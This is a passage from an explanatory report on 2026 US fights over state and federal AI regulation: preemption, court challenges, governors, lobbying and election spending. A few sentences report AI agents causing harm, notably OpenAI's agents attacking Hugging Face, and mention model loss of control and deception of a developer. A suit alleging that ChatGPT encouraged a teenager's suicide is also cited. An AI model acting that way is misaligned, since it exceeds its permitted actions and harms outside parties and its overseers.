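Trahan and Obernolte spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, protections for children and control over what they buy. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, according to Capitol Releases.

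If Congress passed this version, states would struggle to improve on the federal disclosure rules, but they might still be able to adopt the strongest measures. A shutdown power and a cap on AI that builds AI do not clearly fall into any of the three areas. The outside testing that California proposed in November probably overlaps with auditing, so companies would have good reason to challenge it.

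In a summary published on November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states set stricter rules than the federal one but not weaker ones. A federal ceiling would prohibit stricter state rules. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents were 15 days, a ceiling would override New York's 72-hour deadline, while a floor would preserve it and override only state deadlines longer than 15 days.

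A federal floor would protect existing state laws, but it would not give companies the single rule they want. It would also require someone to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. That is easy if the laws differ only in their deadlines. It is harder if the state requires faster reports but no audits, because the answer depends on whether a court compares the laws provision by provision or as a whole.

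The FRONTIER Act and other bills are pending in Congress. One, a bipartisan bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A federal shutdown power would avoid the problem of one state switching off a model for the whole country, but it would leave the decision to an administration that favors faster AI development.

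### Preemption without a new law

Federal law can displace state law in two main ways. With express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something, as it did with airline prices. With implied preemption, a court concludes that federal law displaces a state law even though Congress wrote no such ban. A court can conclude this because nobody could obey both laws, because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or because federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state ones.

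No federal statute expressly preempts state laws on frontier models, so the administration has tried an implied preemption argument. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement about Colorado's AI law. The FTC argued that developers who fear liability for discrimination could alter their models' answers in ways that mislead users. A developer trying to follow Colorado's law might then break federal law. The commission raised similar concerns about the milder law that replaced the original.

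EPIC replied in comments on July 31 that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reported. The FTC also assumes that a developer would have to mislead users to avoid discrimination, but the developer could often disclose what it had changed. Courts do not have to accept an agency's policy statement as law, and this one was still a proposal as of late November.

The FTC's argument is even weaker against state laws on frontier models. A company can publish a safety framework or report an incident without misleading anyone, and California's SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state laws also have little to conflict with because there is no federal law on frontier models, though that would change if Congress passed even a weak one.

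### Can a state regulate what happens elsewhere?

The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts have long read it as also limiting what states can do when Congress has not passed a law on the matter. A state generally may not favor its own businesses over those of other states, and a court can strike down a state law whose burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs its local benefits.

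Opponents of state AI laws want a broader limit that bars states from passing laws with large effects elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected that limit in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. They argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa.

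All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that affect business elsewhere. They divided over whether the burden on trade was too great, and California won 5 to 4. Most of the justices also kept the balancing test available for future cases.

That decision makes the frontier laws easier to defend. SB 53 applies equally to developers inside and outside California, and most of the companies it covers are based there, so it is hard to call the law protectionist. Compliance also appears to cost large developers very little, so it is hard to argue that the burden clearly outweighs the benefits. Like the pork producers, an AI company that wants to sell in California can reasonably be expected to follow the state's rules.

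Stronger laws would be easier to challenge. The Court distinguished California's pork law from laws that directly regulate dealings outside a state by people with no connection to it. California would have trouble defending a cap on automated AI research that a company did in Texas if the company never offered the resulting model in California. It would have a better case if the company sold the model to Californians, or if the research threatened computer systems in the state. A nationwide shutdown order would also impose a much larger burden than a disclosure rule, so it would need stronger evidence of danger.

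### Does forced disclosure violate free speech?

The First Amendment protects people and companies from government orders to speak as well as from censorship. But the government can require many kinds of disclosure, such as warnings on products. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been fairly lenient toward laws that require a business to give customers factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. They are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

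The frontier laws require developers to disclose both facts, such as a model's release date and supported languages, and judgments, such as an assessment of whether the model could help cause a catastrophe. Experts disagree about many of these risks, so a developer might accept the factual disclosures but challenge the required assessments.

The closest precedent for a challenge to California's SB 53 is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought the law probably forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could argue that SB 53 does the same by making developers define dangerous AI abilities.

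California could reasonably answer that a finding about whether a model can explain how to grow a pathogen is closer to a product test result than to a political opinion, and that SB 53 lets each company choose its own danger thresholds. But the argument for disclosure gets weaker as a report moves from test results to general statements about how worried the public should be.

A better guide may come from another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI challenged it as compelled speech, and a judge refused to block it. By April 2026 xAI had appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The appeals court is the same one that decided *X Corp.*

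xAI has also challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, with support from the Justice Department, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On September 4 a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the state passed it to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that xAI has appealed. Since the ruling turned mostly on the delay, it gives other states little guidance about free speech.

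### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

The case with the most federal involvement is *xAI v. Weiser*, which challenges Colorado's law on the use of AI in important decisions about people. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, making six constitutional claims. It argued that the law would force its Grok model to promote Colorado's views on subjects like racial justice, and that the state was burdening interstate commerce. xAI also claimed unequal treatment and a lack of due process, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

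The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that this was the first time the department had intervened against a state AI law. Federal law gives the department a right to join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important to the public, so the judge approved the request the same day.

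The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's AI law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not that federal law preempted it. The department objected to two parts of the law. One required companies to prevent unintended differences in how AI treated people of different races or sexes, which the department thought would push them to take race and sex into account. The other exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

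A victory on that theory would barely affect the frontier laws, because they do not require developers to adjust results by race or sex. xAI's free speech and Commerce Clause claims could matter more to California, New York and Illinois. But the judge has not ruled on any of the claims.

On April 27 a magistrate judge paused the case and barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law. All the parties had asked for a pause because lawmakers were about to rewrite the law. The order also covers the replacement that lawmakers passed in May.

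As a result, the state will not be able to enforce the replacement law as soon as it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules before that date. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set a public hearing on the draft rules for October 26. Once the rules are final, xAI has 28 days to ask the court to block the law. The state cannot penalize conduct that occurs before the court rules on that request or in the 14 days after the ruling.

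If the attorney general adopted the rules on December 31, xAI would have until January 28 to file. If the judge then ruled for Colorado on March 31, the state could act only on violations that occurred after April 14. A business could therefore ignore the law for its first three and a half months without a penalty from the state.

xAI may also have less to challenge. EPIC points out that the new law removed many of the disputed provisions, which could make some or all of the claims moot. The order lets xAI amend its complaint to target the new law instead. As of November 16, the court's records showed no such request and no ruling on whether either version was constitutional.

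### The White House accord

While Congress and the courts have moved slowly, the administration has relied on voluntary agreements. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

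In November, the Justice Department formed a second AI task force, separate from the one that challenges state laws. The new task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and is its main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, as Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

The accord could bring results sooner than state law. Under the accord, the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors a year before Illinois begins requiring audits in January 2028. National standards for internal controls would also spare companies from dealing with several states.

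A voluntary agreement does not preempt state law, and a company can abandon it more easily than a legal duty. If a company publicly promised an audit and then did not get one, a state could try to sue it for deceiving consumers. Once Illinois's audit requirement starts, the state can seek a fine for a missed audit without showing that anyone was deceived. The value of an audit also depends on what the auditor can see and who gets to read the results.

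### What the midterms may change

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think the election could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight of AI.

A broad moratorium is now very unlikely to pass. Trahan's idea of a federal floor has a better chance in a Democratic House, but any bill that this Congress does not pass will lapse in early January and have to be reintroduced. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would probably have to win over some Republicans.

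President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. He has asked for a minimal national standard that limits the states, while a federal floor would let California and New York keep adding to their rules. One possible deal would pair strong federal audits with federal disclosure rules that states could not exceed. Companies might accept this in exchange for filing only one set of reports. Safety advocates would have to decide whether the audits were worth giving up the states' power to respond when the federal rules became outdated.

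The New York and Illinois laws will take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress takes office. By the time it can vote on a national standard, large developers will already be filing with both states.

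## Why are Republican governors divided?

The dispute over state AI regulation does not follow party lines, although Democratic governors signed all three frontier laws and a Republican president wants to stop other states from copying them. Colorado's Democratic governor supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, while 17 of the country's 27 Republican governors signed a letter against it. The Republican Governors Association lists Spencer Cox of Utah and Sarah Sanders of Arkansas among the signers. Illinois lawmakers of both parties supported the state's frontier bill nearly unanimously, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

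Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Ron DeSantis of Florida, who are not on the list, also disagree with each other. Abbott signed a law that requires little of AI companies and told state agencies to protect federal funding if Congress blocked such laws. DeSantis spent months trying to get an AI bill through a Republican-controlled legislature.

Most of these fights are about consumer protection, especially for children. Utah's HB 286 was an exception because it also covered catastrophic risk, and the White House opposed it.

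### Texas: a law about intent

Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act on June 22, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. An earlier version would have required companies to test "high-risk" AI systems before deployment, but the new bill dropped that requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act was reintroduced to State House*. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes the final law as "business friendly".

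The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) bans a short list of uses. Nobody may develop or deploy AI in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Companies also may not make AI solely to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. Some rules apply only to government agencies, which may not use AI to give people social scores and must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

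The state usually has to prove what the company intended. Suppose a chatbot encourages a depressed teenager to commit suicide. If the company was careless, or rushed the chatbot out to beat a competitor, it probably has not broken this law, because it did not aim to cause self-harm. Similarly, showing that hiring software rejects far more women than men is not enough by itself to prove discrimination.

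Under Texas's intent test, an honest company can be fairly sure that it is complying, which was much harder under Colorado's "reasonable care" standard. The test also avoids the Justice Department's main objection to Colorado's law, that it pushed companies to adjust results by race or sex. But most harm from AI is unintended, including the damage that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did in 2026.

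Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. A company that does so and documents it owes nothing. Otherwise, fines run from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, plus up to $40,000 for each day a violation continues. The attorney general cannot seek a fine over a system that nobody has deployed, so the act would do little about dangerous behavior by a model still in testing.

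The act also creates a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test AI without some of the usual licenses and rules. An applicant must describe its system, assess the effects on consumers and safety, and explain how it would deal with problems. An approved company can test for up to 36 months, which officials can extend, and must report every quarter on performance, risks and feedback. The state cannot punish the company for breaking a waived rule, but the act's own bans still apply.

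Officials can use a sandbox to learn how a medical or financial product works before they write permanent rules for it. But frontier developers have little reason to join one, since Texas does not require a license to build or release a frontier model.

Abbott's signing message was cautious. Congress was still considering the moratorium, and states that ignored it could have lost federal money. Abbott wrote that he was signing "because it is unclear what federal law may ultimately say", and he wanted agencies to protect the funding if the federal government did block state enforcement. He did not defend the state's right to regulate AI. The act also overrides city and county rules on the use of AI, much as Trump wants Congress to override state rules.

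Texas has had little time to enforce the law. The attorney general had until September 1, 2026, to open the online complaint system that triggers the act's investigative powers. Lawmakers normally meet only in odd-numbered years, so their first regular chance to revise the act comes in January 2027.

### Florida: a governor against his own party

In December 2025, DeSantis proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" for consumers. Greenberg Traurig's *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis Announces Proposed Citizens Bill of Rights* (2025) reported that he also wanted to keep residents from paying for very large AI data centers and to let local governments refuse them.

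The resulting bill, SB 482, would have barred children from opening accounts with companion chatbots without a parent's consent. It would have let parents read their children's conversations and limit their use of the chatbots. It would also have restricted government contracts with certain AI companies, according to AI Law Wiki's *Florida AI Bill of Rights 2026*. The state Senate passed it 35 to 2 on March 4, 2026.

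The bill then failed in the House. Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, refused to bring it up and told reporters he shared the White House's view of state AI laws (Axios, *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). He argued that AI policy belonged at the federal level (WPTV, *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill*).

DeSantis added AI to a special session in April. He predicted that voters would ask House members, "Why are you siding with big tech against the people of this state?" (Florida Phoenix, *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting*, 2026). On April 28, minutes after opening the session, Perez made clear that the House would work only on a new congressional map. DeSantis complained that no House Republican had filed an AI bill (Costeines, *'Political Shenanigans'*, 2026).

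Loyalty to Trump's policy explains part of this result, but Perez and DeSantis were already feuding. The Miami Herald reported that the House also rejected DeSantis's plan for wider vaccine exemptions at the same time, and that plan was unrelated to Trump's position on AI. Supporters of the AI bill promised to keep trying, but DeSantis leaves office in January 2027 and the next governor may not share his interest in the bill.

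### Utah: a sandbox and a frontier bill

Utah has had an AI sandbox since 2024. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates an agreement with each company, which can reduce penalties or allow more time to fix violations while the company tests its product. National Law Review describes agreements with ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers; Dentacor, for help diagnosing dental conditions; and Doctronic, for prescription refills. In 2026 lawmakers added agreements that clarify how existing law applies to a new product.

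Governor Cox likes this approach because it does not tell companies how to develop their models. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work at Google, wanted to go further. His bill, HB 286, had the same main thresholds as California's SB 53. Large developers would have had to publish and follow a safety plan for catastrophic risks. Those with at least a million monthly users and chatbots that minors were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan.

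Fiefia told colleagues about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. Raine's family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. The Texas act would probably not apply to such a case without proof of the company's intent. HB 286 would have required a company to report a chatbot's behavior, regardless of the company's intent, if the same behavior by a person would count as intentionally or recklessly causing a child's death, injury or severe distress.

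HB 286 was also stronger than SB 53 on some catastrophic risks. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required large developers to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, even if nobody had been hurt. The three frontier laws that passed do not require a report at that stage. Developers would also have had to report a loss of control that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and Utah would not have needed to show that the model had deceived its developer. That would have made it easier to require a report on the Hugging Face attack, though the attack still might not have qualified. The bill did not require outside audits, and its usual reporting deadline was 15 days, as in California.

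A Utah House committee approved HB 286 by 8 to 0 on January 27, 2026. On February 12, the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda", without naming a provision to change or a legal problem. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, mentioned national security concerns but did not explain them when reporters asked.

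The dates make the memo's effect hard to judge. The House set the bill aside on February 5, a week before the memo. But White House officials had been privately urging Fiefia to drop it, in several conversations over about two weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That pressure may have started early enough to influence the House. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said the memo created enough confusion to doom the bill. House Speaker Mike Schultz said that he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the legislation, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

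HB 286 died when the session ended on March 6. It never left the House, according to the Better Utah Institute's record of the bill, although some news outlets reported that the Senate defeated it. A separate bill on companion chatbots passed the House 68 to 1 but failed in the Senate, 12 to 15, so Utah lawmakers were also divided about child safety rules that did not involve frontier risk.

### The governors' reasons

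A week after the memo, Cox told a Washington audience that "regulation should be left to the states", KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported. Many Republicans have long made the same argument about other subjects. In March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that state AI laws were "fully consistent with conservative principles", according to Axios.

Republicans most often make exceptions to their party's preference for light regulation to protect children. Cox accepted that competition with China might justify leaving model development alone, but not "selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". The administration has partly accepted this exception, since Trump's executive order exempted child safety laws from the preemption he asked Congress for. HB 286, which combined child protection with rules on frontier models, still failed.

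Some governors also distrust technology companies, partly because of experience with social media. "You do not hate these companies enough", Cox told a room of technology executives, according to the Kiowa County Press. DeSantis has attacked the "Big Tech cartel", and in his proclamation for the special session he accused large technology companies of "dangerous and deceptive practices". This distrust is a reason to make companies prove their claims, and the same reasoning could apply to frontier safety as well as to chatbots.

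Republicans on the other side worry about growth and competition. Virginia's Glenn Youngkin cited the effect on startups when he vetoed an AI bill in 2025. Even Cox has warned that with a "hodgepodge" of state laws, "we would lose this global race", as Deseret News (2025) reported. But he opposed a moratorium that would have overridden Utah's law.

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted that national security was the White House's real motive for opposing HB 286. He pointed out that David Sacks, then Trump's main AI adviser, had pushed to loosen limits on selling Nvidia chips to China, which Toscano considered a far greater security risk than Fiefia's bill.

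The governors' own statements show less evidence of loyalty to the president. Perez and Schultz openly took account of the administration's views, but both are legislators. In his message, Abbott deferred to federal law and protected federal money, which a governor might do under any president. The White House can also influence a state without the governor's support, because one legislative leader can stop a bill.

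After opposing the White House on AI, Fiefia ran against a sitting Republican state senator in the June primary and won 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One primary cannot show that voters supported HB 286, but his win may make other Republicans less afraid to sponsor a similar bill.

### How much of this is about catastrophe?

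| | Texas HB 149 | Florida SB 482 | Utah HB 286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's position | Abbott signed it but deferred to federal law | DeSantis championed it | Cox objected to White House interference |
| Main consumer protections | Bans on certain intentional misuses | Parental consent and controls for companion chatbots | Child protection plans for large chatbots |
| Duties on catastrophic risk | None | None among its main provisions | Safety plans, risk summaries and incident reports |
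| Result | In force since January 2026 | Passed the Senate, blocked in the House | Died in the House |

Of these bills, only the Texas act became law, and it requires no safety framework or incident report. Republican support for state AI laws therefore does not imply support for state laws on catastrophic risk. A governor who wants parents to control a child's chatbot may still think the federal government should handle biological weapons and loss of control over AI.

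Cox has moved toward that division of labor. On September 14, 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, he asked Congress for mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. The first two were central to HB 286. Cox said he did not want a moratorium on AI, but urged developers to "ensure model capability does not outpace controllability". The same day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

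Governors of both parties have since taken a similar position. Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, announced a bipartisan group on AI in October, citing federal inaction. In November the National Governors Association called for a federal framework for national risks, with states protecting consumers, workers and children (Stanciuc, 2026, *'Humans must stay in control'*). This division of responsibility would suit Cox and perhaps Abbott, but it would leave catastrophic risk to a Congress that has not passed a law on it.

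Fiefia moves to the Utah Senate in 2027 and could reintroduce his bill there. But the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress, would block the core of such a bill, Broadband Breakfast reported. Utah might then be able to require developers to plan for protecting children from chatbots, but not to report the theft of a frontier model.

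## Who tries to sway state policy, and how?

The White House could pressure Utah's lawmakers with a one-sentence memo. Groups with less power help write bills, lobby governors, pay for election ads and, in California, try to put laws on the ballot. AI became a major subject of campaign spending in 2026, and the safety side outspent its opponents in the most expensive race. There is little sign so far that either side's election spending changed state policy.

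### Who lobbies for and against

In California, an outside group can "sponsor" a bill, meaning it helps write the bill and lobbies for it. Three groups sponsored SB 53: Encode, which began as a youth movement; Secure AI Project, which focuses on severe AI risks; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns mainly about economic power. US nonprofits generally don't have to name their donors publicly, so outsiders can trace only part of the money behind such groups.

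Venture investors supply much of the money on the deregulatory side. They argue that state rules would burden start-ups, including the ones they invest in. Trade groups speak for more established companies. CCIA opposes mandatory audits, and lobbyists in New York wanted uniform state laws. Think tanks supply arguments and cost estimates, but not all of them oppose every law. The American Enterprise Institute's John Bailey supports required disclosure and objects mainly to detailed technical rules.

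Some people have worked on more than one side. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the expert group behind SB 53 and later joined Anthropic. Such moves spread expertise, but they also mean a state may be getting advice from a company's future employees.

Lawmakers also lobby the companies. In a September 2026 letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind the three state frontier laws urged developers to slow down together. They wrote that coordination among developers was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

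### Where the AI companies stand

The largest developers disagreed about SB 1047 in 2024, and some have changed their positions since.

| Company | On SB 1047 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ambivalent, with tentative support for an amended version | Supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it in August 2026 |
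| Google | Opposed | Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a call for a global pact on human control of AI |
| Meta | Opposed | Its chief scientist signed a July 2026 letter on slowing AI |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported the bill | Challenged laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota in court |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why the company supported the three state laws that passed. Anthropic had been less sure about SB 1047, partly because it thought the bill covered companies that were too small.

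OpenAI changed its position the most. It asked for a stronger SB 53 a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack may have changed minds inside the company, but OpenAI also has reason to look cooperative because California's attorney general is investigating it.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on November 30, 2026, for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Yet Brockman is one of the biggest donors to Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. These positions are compatible if Brockman wants strict limits that only the federal government sets. But Congress has not set any, so blocking state laws now would leave developers with few limits.

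Musk's record is also less contradictory than it looks, because the laws xAI challenged deal with training data, discrimination and sexual images, while SB 1047 dealt with catastrophes. He may think states should regulate only the worst risks, though xAI would also save money by winning these cases.

A company's positions on specific bills reveal more than its broad statements about regulation. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation", but a company could agree with that and still oppose every bill that would expose it to fines.

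### Money in the 2026 elections

Most of the election money came through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale also donated, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

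The model for AI companies' election spending came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. A group builds up a large fund and uses it to attack candidates who favor strict rules and help friendly ones in both parties. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the stated targets of the AI spending are state AI rules and the lawmakers who push them.

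Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from federal filings that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. That condition limits the company's role in elections less than it seems to, because its gift can pay for the nonprofit's other work and free other donors' money for campaigns.

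The two networks spent $50.7 million on the congressional primaries. By the end of the general election, AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Stan cites. These totals leave out state races, where super PACs on both sides were also spending (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Meta has backed its own groups focused on state politics. For a company worried about state laws, a state legislative seat may matter more than one in Congress, and it usually costs much less to contest.

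The networks mostly avoided close races in the fall. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. In the largest exception, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

A super PAC's win count is poor evidence of its influence, because the group can back candidates who would have won anyway. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

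### The race that drew the most money

New York Assembly member Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th District in 2026. The winner of the Democratic primary there almost always wins the seat. The table shows the main outside spending reported by NOTUS and by Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

| Who spent | Purpose | Amount |
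|---|---|---|
| Safety groups, including Public First | Support Bores | $19 million |
| Leading the Future | Oppose Bores | $8 million |
| Super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | Support Micah Lasher | $10 million |

Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two AI networks, while Rogelberg's count of $27 million includes a wider set of safety groups. Even the lower figure is 42% of the two networks' total spending on primaries.

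Leading the Future targeted Bores because of his AI legislation. Before the vote, Bores warned that the attack would deter other state lawmakers and members of Congress, Newsday reported. Lasher, a fellow Assembly member, also campaigned on AI safety but kept his distance from both networks. He won on June 23 with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", Lasher told the AI companies that night, and promised to pursue much the same regulatory agenda as Bores.

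Bores lost, but too many things influenced the race to isolate the effect of any one of them, including Leading the Future's spending. AI groups spent more than twice as much for him as against him, so he should have won if AI money had decided the race. With Bloomberg's $10 million included, spending on the two sides was almost even, with $19 million for Bores and $18 million either against him or for Lasher. Lasher was also the favorite and had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler.

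The money may matter more as a threat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wants them to expect an attack if they regulate AI without the industry, and Public First wants them to expect help. This effect would be hard to see because a lawmaker who quietly drops a bill leaves no record.

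The visible evidence suggests that any deterrent effect was limited. Illinois lawmakers passed the strictest of the three state laws in May 2026, nine months after Leading the Future began operating. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his primary after defying the White House over his AI bill. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also doubted that Bores's loss would make future candidates afraid to support AI safety. But Bores had a national profile and $19 million in outside support, which an ordinary state legislator facing a similar attack would probably lack.

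### California's ballot measures

Californians can pass a law without the Legislature if enough voters sign a petition to put it on the ballot. People filed at least five AI initiatives for 2026, but none appears to have reached the November ballot. Ballotpedia's account of the nine citizen initiatives and five legislative proposals that qualified does not mention one on AI.

Two of the five measures dealt with children and chatbots. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's measure largely repeated existing law, while a rival one from the child advocacy group Common Sense Media would have banned some AI systems for children. Both were written so that the one with more votes would cancel the other. On January 9, Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI announced a merged measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, given parents more control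 and banned advertising aimed at children.

Before OpenAI partnered with Common Sense Media on a ballot measure on AI safety for kids, it had lobbied against a similar bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. OpenAI may have changed its approach because a company that helps write a measure can influence its limits. In March, EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides or psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT. Another critic told LAist that later changes to the measure would need a two-thirds vote of the Legislature, which could lock in weak rules as the technology changed.

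Two others came from Alexander Oldham, an East Bay resident with no campaign experience. Ballotpedia (2025) reported that one would have created a commission with the power to license AI companies and refuse requests to make their systems more capable. That would have gone further than any state law on frontier models. Oldham dropped both measures and blamed pressure from OpenAI, according to *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI*. But he also said he had never meant them as a serious campaign. The fifth initiative would have made charitable research organizations use their assets only for their original charitable purposes.

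An unpaid campaign had little chance anyway. Oldham needed 546,651 signatures for one of his measures, according to the California Secretary of State. At the 2024 average cost of $15.08 per required signature, collecting them would have cost:

546,651 × $15.08 ≈ $8.2 million

Initiatives can therefore help wealthy companies and donors at least as much as ordinary citizens. Sponsors can also bargain with an initiative by offering to withdraw it in return for a deal. They withdrew six measures on other subjects in such deals before the June 25 deadline.

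### What polls can tell a lawmaker

Many Americans are worried about AI, but few treat it as a top political issue. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. When Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, though its importance had risen more than any other issue's. Rogelberg reported both results.

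Polls by advocacy groups warrant more caution. TechEquity, which campaigns for strong AI laws, found that 70% of Californians support them, but each respondent could interpret "strong" differently.

People who support regulating AI may also want very different bills. They could prefer SB 53's disclosure rules, SB 1047's ban on risky releases, limits on children's chatbots, or just the right to sue. New York's legislature first passed a RAISE Act with a release ban, but Governor Hochul signed a version without one, and a general poll on AI regulation could not have shown which version voters preferred.

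A more useful poll question would describe both the rule and its drawback, such as "Should the state require outside tests of powerful AI models, even if new models then reach the public three months later?" Support for the rule would probably be higher if the question mentioned a possible cyberattack but not the delay. Even a carefully worded question might mostly measure first impressions, because few people have thought about audits of AI companies.

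The low ranking also affects how much lobbying matters. If few people vote on AI, a governor can weaken a bill without losing many votes, while companies and advocacy groups will remember the decision. Voters do act when an AI project affects them directly. On November 3, they sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported. But someone who votes against a data center because it is noisy and might raise electricity bills may not have a view on how OpenAI should test its models.

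### Would safety rules protect the biggest companies?

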